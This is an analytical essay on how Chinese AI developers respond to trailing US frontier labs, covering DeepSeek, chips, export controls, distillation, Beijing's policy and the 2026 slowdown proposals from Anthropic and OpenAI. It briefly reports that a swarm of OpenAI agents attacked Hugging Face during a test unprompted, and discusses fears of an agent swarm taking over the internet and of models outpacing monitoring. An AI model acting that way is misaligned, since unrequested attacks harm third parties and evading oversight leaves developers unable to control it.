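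In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek is now working on agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Next come models that keep learning after training, then models that improve themselves, and finally robots. He also calls restraint a strategy, arguing that AI will be so valuable that a company can live well on a small share of the proceeds, while one that tries to take everything will meet resistance and fail. DeepSeek therefore sets its prices to recover the cost of its machines in ten months, though he thinks doubling its prices would nearly double its revenue. Caixin (2026) reports that in the same month DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its V4 Pro model permanent.

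If the transcript is accurate, Liang is passing up some of the income that a good second-rank model could earn because chasing it would distract from research. That is nearly the opposite of accepting second place, though an outsider could easily mistake the low prices for acceptance, since a company content with second place would also compete on price. Founders who need investors often exaggerate their ambition, but few do so by telling investors that they won't maximise profit.

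DeepSeek has also moved closer to selling products. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* reports that in August the company published software that lets models use tools, and later presented a design for an agent that works on many tasks at once. An internal version already finds and fixes faults in DeepSeek's own programs. Agents are both the current step in Liang's plan and what business customers pay for, so this work doesn't show which motive is stronger.

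### What other developers expect, and what they do

In January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu (now Z.ai) held a summit in Beijing, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates much of it. The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, who then led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that already very optimistic. Business Today (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough at less than 20%.

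Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was "quite high". But he said China first had to solve its shortage of chip-making machines and find more business customers willing to pay and more people willing to take risky bets. In his experience, Chinese teams can copy almost anything within months once someone has shown that it works, but hesitate over problems that may have no solution. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap might be widening. He said Chinese developers felt good about leading among open models, but most of the best American models were closed.

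None of the speakers proposed to stop trying. Tang hoped that Chinese developers would win by persisting longest, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Low odds don't rule out serious effort, since in the simple contest model a follower with a one-in-five chance of winning still spends money on the race. The speakers also had a reason to be gloomy in public. The moderator ended the panel by asking for more capital and computing power for Chinese AI, and that request is easier to justify if Chinese developers are behind.

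Chinese developers' releases in 2026 suggest that they are trying to close the gap. Moonshot replaced its best model three times in ten months, from Kimi K2.5 in January to K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. DeepSeek released V4 in April and has since upgraded its smaller Flash model. Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 in June with GLM-5.3, and Alibaba continued its Qwen series. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, entered the field with its MiMo models only in 2025, when the discouragement effect should have kept newcomers out. JPMorgan analysts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) concluded that the United States still leads in capability while China competes on cost, openness and distribution. Chinese developers compete in these ways while also trying to catch up in capability, because cheap models bring in users while the next attempt is in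 training.

Some start-ups did give up trying to close the gap. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to build large models. In January 2025 he said that only big companies could afford to keep training the largest ones, and part of his team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Within months, 01.AI was helping businesses use DeepSeek's models. Baichuan, another early start-up, turned to medicine. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had predicted in 2024 that two or three of its six start-up rivals would survive. At least two of them, Moonshot and Z.ai, are still near the top of the Chinese field.

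Lack of money explains these exits as well as it does those of the American start-ups. But open-weight models made the decision to leave easier. Once DeepSeek had published a strong model that anyone could download, a company like 01.AI could stop training its own and still have something good to sell.

### The large technology firms

Alibaba has stated the most ambitious goal of any large Chinese firm. In a September 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, chief executive Eddie Wu said AGI now looked inevitable and would only be a beginning. He described three stages on the way to superintelligence, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself using data it gathers from the physical world. He expects only five or six giant cloud platforms to supply the world with AI, and wants Alibaba to run one of them.

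Alibaba plans to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years and has said it will spend more than that (Alibaba, 2025). The plan averages about $18 billion a year, roughly an eighth of what Meta expects to invest in 2026. That is enough to make a serious attempt to stay close to the leaders, but hardly enough to outspend them.

Wu's plan also doesn't require Alibaba to have the best model. He wants Qwen to become the "Android" of AI, a free platform that other companies build on, and Alibaba earns money when they rent its computers. A model slightly behind the frontier could fill that role. Lin's account of daily work at Qwen fits this reading. He said at the January summit that meeting delivery requirements used up the vast majority of his company's computing power, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation.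 So although Alibaba's stated goal is superintelligence, it puts customers first when chips are short.

Accepting a capability gap is also harder for Chinese firms than it was for Apple and Microsoft, which had access to a leader's model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese company that gives up on the frontier has to build on another Chinese company's model, which is also behind. Accepting the gap therefore hurts the Chinese industry more than it hurts a single American company, which gives Chinese firms a reason to keep at least one domestic developer near the frontier.

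### Catching up with few chips

According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, while Anthropic rents about 325,000 from SpaceX alone. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain. In late 2024 the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had access to more than 50,000 chips of that generation, though some may have been the slower versions that Nvidia made for China. On either figure, DeepSeek has far fewer chips than the American leaders. Liang says that even the difference in talent results from the difference in computing power, because his researchers can run fewer experiments.

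One response is to get more out of each chip. A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into many groups and uses only a few of them for each fragment of text. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each fragment, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an equally large model that uses all its parameters. A running model must also store intermediate results for the text it has already processed. DeepSeek found a way to compress these to 5% to 13% of the usual size, which lets a chip serve more users. Moonshot adopted a training algorithm that it says doubles what a model learns from a given amount of text.

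Lin thinks scarcity encourages work on efficiency, because rich laboratories have less need to use chips efficiently. But a more efficient method can narrow the gap only until the leader adopts it too, and DeepSeek usually publishes its methods. Once American developers adopt a method that doubles what every chip can do, both sides gain equally, and the side with sixteen times the computing power keeps its sixteenfold advantage.

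Releasing open weights also saves chips, since customers can run the model on their own machines instead of the developer's. Outside programmers adapt the models too, and Alibaba counted more than 170,000 variants of Qwen by September 2025. Liang believes that openness helps him keep good researchers, who like to see others build on their work. Open weights also attract users in places where customers would never send their data to a Chinese server. These benefits help a trailing developer stay in business, but they do little directly to improve its next model.

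Making chips in China is the slowest way to get more computing power, but the only one that could end the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. In 2026, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch expects Huawei's individual chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, because Nvidia keeps improving its own. Huawei's output depends mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese factories to make enough of it to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes a system of 8,192 chips. This design works reasonably well for training but does less to lower the cost of running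 a finished model.

Liang is more hopeful than Epoch. He predicts in the transcript that within a year nobody will consider the software for Chinese chips a serious weakness, and that production capacity will be the only bottleneck. DeepSeek is working with 16,000 Ascend 950s and building programming tools that make it easier to move models between different kinds of chips. By Epoch's comparison, the Ascend chips equal about 8,000 H100s, which is a large addition for DeepSeek but very small by American standards. DeepSeek's new shareholders include SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and the memory maker CXMT. DeepSeek has also developed its own chip, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding*.

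Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips abroad. The US export controls of 2022 restricted where chips could go but didn't stop a company in Hangzhou from using a data centre in Malaysia over the internet. Press reports in late 2025 described Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as training models in Southeast Asia. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they get this way. Developers that rely on this access still depend on American decisions, because Washington could try to block it.

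### Distillation

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, shows how common this has become. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

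The mathematics shows why copying narrows a gap more easily than it produces a lead. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to some question, and $q(y)$ the student's probability of giving the same answer. In its basic form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term on the right, $H(p)$, depends only on the teacher, so training the student can't change it. The second term measures how far the student's answers differ from the teacher's. It is zero when the two models answer identically and positive otherwise. A perfectly trained student therefore answers exactly as its teacher does, and the procedure doesn't reward it for doing better.

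Developers can improve on this a little. If a teacher solves a mathematics problem in 60% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct solutions, the student may learn to solve it nearly every time. The student can then practise on problems that a machine can check. But the developer needs its own research and chips for problems the teacher never solves. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

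Copying also takes time, and a follower can copy only the models a leader sells, not those it keeps for internal use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on it for their latest models. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies these as the Flash model that DeepSeek released on 17 October and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the following week. If The Information's report is right, the two laboratories needed six or seven weeks to improve their own models using a new American one.

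In July, Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators in Chengdu about Chinese companies copying American models, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against firms whose copying amounted to theft. In September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. On 20 November, OpenAI attributed some attempts to copy its models' internal reasoning to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI said it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week for trying to copy its models.

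Chinese officials replied in Chengdu that distillation is a standard technique, which is true. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented on the report about Astra when the Thai news site RYT9 covered it. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to build competing models, but breaking a supplier's terms isn't necessarily a crime, and Reuters notes that distillation itself is legal.

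Sources disagree about how much of the Chinese progress comes from copying. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Neither side has published a measurement, and both have a stake in the answer, since the official has sanctions to justify and the insiders have reputations to protect.

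New defences may soon provide better evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on copying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attackers who tried to extract the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If copying is the main source of Chinese progress, the Chinese lag should grow in 2027. But hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because a follower may be able to get much of what it wants from the answers that any customer can buy. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and one on what ordinary users see. After further training, the first copy did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the second did better with less.

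### Two readings of Beijing's aims

On one reading, the Chinese government wants to lead the world in frontier AI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to face up to the gap in basic theory and key technologies and to redouble efforts. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, argue that state-backed institutes are pursuing general intelligence by several routes besides large language models, including systems modelled on the brain. If they are right, the government may be hoping to leapfrog the American companies.

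The state has also moved closer to DeepSeek, the leading laboratory. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that officials invited Liang to a symposium in January 2025 to give his opinion on government policy. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts state-owned money at 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, and the investors include the state-controlled telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom.

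On the other reading, Beijing cares most about using AI throughout the economy and can tolerate a gap between the best Chinese and American models. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It set no comparable date for matching the best American model. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a package for manufacturing that supports training, adapting and distilling models for industrial use. Fortune (2026) describes the national goal as a "token economy" built on efficient open models and practical applications.

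The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain the most from a general-purpose technology such as electricity by spreading it widely, and that inventing it first matters less. Ding considered China weak at spreading new technology, so the AI Plus plan can be read as an attempt to fix that. His argument shows that a government could sensibly put widespread use first, but not that Beijing is content to trail.

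The budgets fit the second reading better. The national AI fund that Beijing created in 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), roughly what Meta plans to spend every three weeks in 2026. Alibaba's three-year spending plan is more than six times as large as the fund. The fund put about $150 million into DeepSeek's second round, or 1% of the money raised. The third phase of the national chip fund, from 2024, is much larger, at 344 billion yuan. These figures understate public support because they leave out local subsidies, cheap electricity and any secret spending. Still, a government determined to have the best model soon would probably concentrate the country's scarce chips in one or two laboratories, but at least half a dozen Chinese developers still train large models separately.

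Beijing's treatment of American chips is stronger evidence of its priorities. In the summer of 2025, Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a weakened chip that Chinese developers wanted, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. A government in a hurry to reach the frontier would have taken every chip available. Beijing chose to protect demand for Huawei's products and accepted slower progress in models.

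The Chinese state therefore seems to accept the gap for now while preparing for a possible attempt to lead later. It lets private companies pursue the frontier largely at their own expense, pushes industry to use whatever they produce, and invests in the chips that any later attempt to lead would require. This could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that frontier models decide wars or that recursive self-improvement was near.

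### Did export controls force acceptance?

American controls clearly contribute to the gap. Liang named them as his main problem in 2024 and still called computing power the main difference in 2026. Lin put the American advantage at one to two orders of magnitude. China Daily argues that the controls have failed, citing DeepSeek and Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In August 2025 the Huawei board member Tao Jingwen said that Chinese hardware companies should already be able to largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs. The people who have to train models on the available chips disagree, and they are better placed to judge.

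Without the controls, China would probably still have been behind, though by less. Yao pointed out that OpenAI began this kind of work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023. The fourfold disadvantage that Liang described in 2024 came from weaker methods and data, and Chinese laboratories also have much less revenue. High-Flyer had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the controls took effect, which reduced their impact on DeepSeek in particular.

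DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have not cut back their largest models or settled into applications, so export controls on chips have not forced them to accept the capability gap. DeepSeek raised far more money after three years of controls than it ever had before. 01.AI and Baichuan did retreat to applications, but mainly because they lacked money. The laboratories can now find capital more easily than chips, so their small scale is a poor measure of how much they want to catch up.

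The controls made Chinese AI companies want more independence from American chips. Beijing had subsidised chip-making long before 2022, but these companies preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to help Huawei. Now DeepSeek writes software for Huawei's chips, Alibaba trains some of its smaller models on chips it designed itself, and Chinese chip makers own part of DeepSeek. Liang calls the situation a historic opportunity for domestic chips. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced further restrictions, which will give Chinese companies another reason to switch to domestic chips.

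In the short run, reducing reliance on Nvidia makes it harder for Chinese developers to catch up. Engineers spend time adapting models to Huawei's chips instead of improving them, and turning away Nvidia chips limits the size of the next model. Huawei aims to match the performance of the most advanced 1.4-nanometre chips only by 2031. Until then, the controls keep Chinese laboratories behind a frontier that most of them still want to reach. Their position is less stable than Apple's, because a laboratory that lacks only chips will speed up as soon as it gets them.

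## What leaders proposed in 2026 and how those behind answered

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for the lead, asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI published its own proposals in November. Smaller developers and Chinese officials mostly objected that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. But several large companies that were behind supported it, while the president of the country with the strongest models refused.

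### A slowdown that keeps the American lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and progress had become much faster since the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, while taking a test, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

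Amodei proposed *pacing*, which means slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. Companies would keep training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid some of these agreements, so Amodei suggested that the US government issue waivers, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement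 with authoritarian ones, mainly China. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes him as saying that either the verification for such an agreement has to be ironclad or the terms have to be so limited that cheating would not threaten anyone's military survival.

Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead despite the slowdown. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips, to act against chip smuggling and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. He made a similar argument in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe.

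The measured lead is much shorter than two years. If Chinese developers are about six months behind and keep up their speed, they would take the lead before the end of an American slowdown that delayed the frontier by a year or two. They would have less to copy, but in Gan's model they would still catch up 12 months after a complete halt. On these figures, Amodei's slowdown can keep the United States ahead only if China slows down too or American controls hold it back. For Chinese developers, the plan therefore means a slower leader and fewer chips.

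Some observers think the American lead is safer than this. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for pacing to endanger Western dominance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz especially doubts that China would go on to push the frontier far on its own. If he is right, a slower America might have to share the lead for a while but would not fall far behind.

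### Anthropic's waiting periods

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, outlining a federal law. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the rules he proposed, which would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Frontier companies would have to admit outside evaluators and assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block unsafe ones.

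Two further rules would affect speed directly. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A government agency could extend the wait. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, however fast the AI works. The other rule would block models above certain capability thresholds until safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power, but he proposed no values. He would keep the export controls and limit China's remote use of data centres.

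Anthropic has taken some smaller steps on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has postponed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to protect the models' parameters against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches their developers' intentions. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. In what Amodei calls an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

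*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, comparable to the leads Google and OpenAI took over each other between November 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic could make up some of the time in later stages of training, so the finished model may be less than six weeks late.

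### OpenAI's capability thresholds

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed a common limit that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models better. A *common ceiling* like this lets every developer advance to the same level and no further.

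Pachocki wants to measure that level partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of unseen text. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most developers do, the recent model typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of $e^{-0.76}$, or 47%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

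Pachocki expects further capabilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. He fears that as soon as 2027, AI could find a series of improvements to pretraining faster than researchers can improve their monitoring. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going beyond it, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he did not settle on a milestone or say who would verify it.

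OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, appeared a few hours after Amodei's second essay and expanded the idea into two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how far AI may surpass people. The second is that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether developers can still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers were applying similar standards. They argued that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

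Amodei wants Congress to make the rules compulsory. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce its limits and what governments would do. OpenAI did say in September that countries should work together on common standards and discuss both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Standards that covered open models would apply to most Chinese developers.

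Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity has a serious weakness as a basis for limits, because step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A ceiling on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in between. Developers also test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot check results from OpenAI's private code. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

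### The answers

Most of the answers below are to Amodei's September essay. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reproduces posts by Altman and Elon Musk, and NPR asked several smaller developers for their views. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* covers Beijing's reaction, and CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* adds Meta's position. The Free Press Journal relays a South China Morning Post report on an early December forum in Hong Kong, where senior Chinese specialists also responded to the leaders' newer essays.

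| Speaker | Place in the ranking | Position | Reason or comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | At or near the front | For pacing | OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Behind in August, near the front by November | For slowing | General support |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Behind | For slowing | General support, but Microsoft opposes limits on open-weight models |
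| Elon Musk, SpaceX (xAI) | Behind | For slowing | "Dario is right" |
| Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg | Somewhat behind | Against limits on open-weight models | Zuckerberg is not among the supporters of slowing that NPR lists |
| David Bellamy, Institute of Foundation Models | About six months behind, by his own estimate | Against a freeze | The company with the strongest model would dominate the market |
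| Nick Frosst, Cohere | Well behind | Against a blanket, private slowdown | It would lock in the advantage of companies with the most computing power, capital and distribution |
| Perplexity, a search company with no link to the measure | Not competing for the best model | Sceptical | Companies may ask for rules that protect their market position |
| Guo Jiakun, Chinese foreign ministry | China is about six months behind | Against | Fearmongering and confrontation disrupt global governance of AI |
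| China Daily, a state newspaper | China is about six months behind | Against | American companies want to preserve their dominance |
| Gao Wen, Peng Cheng Laboratory | China is about six months behind | Against a general slowdown | "Development is paramount" |
| Gong Ke, head of a Chinese AI strategy institute | China is about six months behind | Against | Evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests |
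| Donald Trump | President of the leading country | Against | Only China would be happy |

Bellamy's institute develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He argues that keeping the current gap would make it hard to compete just as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to go public. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, warned that companies shut out of a market have to sell themselves to the leader or close.

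Bellamy and Frosst were objecting to a *freeze*, which is stronger than what Amodei had proposed. Under a freeze, every developer stops at the level it has reached, so one that is six months behind stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. Amodei rejects such a halt. NPR reports that Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate one. Amodei said in November that his rules should exempt smaller companies, which partly weakened Bellamy's objection because an exempt developer could catch up while the leaders wait.

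Frosst's complaint about private coordination still applies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that AI companies should work together voluntarily on standards while governments prepare laws. A company like Cohere has no assurance that it would have a say in those standards.

Trump and the Chinese state media each described Amodei's plan as good for the other side, but they were reacting to different parts of it. The slowdown would give Chinese developers time to catch up, while the controls on chips and distillation would hold them back. Trump already restricts sales of the most advanced chips, so for him the slowdown was mainly a new disadvantage. Beijing had no guarantee that American companies would slow down, but tighter controls would hurt Chinese developers either way.

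Some customers also objected. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit in an American federal court. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that the AI subscriptions consumers pay for will improve more slowly as a result. They will have to show that the companies made such an agreement, because competition law lets each company decide on its own to slow down. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause look like independent decisions. A joint ceiling would be much riskier for the companies without a waiver or a law, which helps explain why Amodei asks for both.

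### Whether rank explains the answers

Support for slowing down did not divide neatly between leaders and followers. Anthropic and OpenAI, at the top of the ranking, proposed it, and Cohere, Bellamy and the Chinese officials, at the bottom, opposed it. But the heads of Microsoft and SpaceX, which are behind, and of Google, which was behind in September, also supported it. Governments did not divide this way either, since Trump refused as firmly as Beijing did.

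Rank also does not explain why some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, two members of Congress with no AI model of their own to protect, have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

Financial ties to the leaders better explain how the companies in the middle responded. Google owns part of Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Anthropic pays rent to SpaceX. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX therefore earn something when a leader does well, while Cohere and the Chinese developers do not. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a follower is also more willing to let the leader win if the follower shares in the success. But Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are also large enough to expect a say in any rules. China Daily compared Amodei's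 plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. There are too few companies to tell whether money or influence matters more.

Musk's support is weak evidence that a trailing developer wants to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his three words endorsed no particular policy, and that xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its own work. Musk also reposted a warning about AI that he had written in 2023, the year he founded xAI. A trailing developer may like rules that bind only the frontier, because they slow its rivals and don't restrict it until it reaches the frontier itself. His support could come from fear of AI or from the hope of catching up.

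Google's conduct raises a similar doubt. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. Hassabis had supported a slowdown in September, but his company was by then benefiting from the process that Amodei most wanted to slow.

Chinese officials share more of Amodei's diagnosis than the foreign ministry's reply suggests, but they reject a remedy that includes restrictions on China. On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety framework. The Straits Times reports that the framework describes a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of AI exceed human control. Amodei had given the same danger as his first reason for slowing down.

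The speakers in Hong Kong also accepted some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong wants compulsory incident reporting, and he cited civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. Amodei also uses aviation as a model for compulsory rules. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, questioned thresholds on technical grounds because developers may not know in advance when a model will cross one. Pachocki's essay supports this doubt, since OpenAI did not foresee which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

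After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks, where they could discuss such limits, and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The Free Press Journal reports that the status of both is unclear. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, do not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Gong proposed that the two countries start modestly by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

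### How much the statements prove

Nearly every company and government that took a position has something to gain from it. Anthropic listed its shares 11 days before Amodei's second essay, and curbs on distillation would protect it from cheap competitors. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University attributes Amodei's stance to that competition, according to CoinGape. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the suggestion was genuine. But Bellamy and Frosst build models that compete with Anthropic's, and the Chinese state owns China Daily.

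A statement that suits the speaker is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a leading company fears AI and that it only wants to protect its position. Suppose also that a fearful company would call for a slowdown 90% of the time and a self-protective one 60% of the time. After hearing such a call, the outsider should put the chance of real fear at

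$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%.$$

An outsider learns more from a step that requires a company to give something up. If 60% of fearful companies would delay a model, but only 15% of self-protective ones would, a delay raises the chance that a company is fearful from 50% to 80%. These percentages are invented, and the result depends on how much the company really gives up.

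It is hard to judge how much Anthropic loses by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The critic believes the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise shows only that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, not that they welcomed it.

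OpenAI's September pause is also ambiguous, because it followed several security incidents that would have pressured any company to stop. Its perplexity scores are better evidence, because OpenAI published them voluntarily and so showed competitors where it stood. Outside evaluators could eventually make such claims easier to check, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

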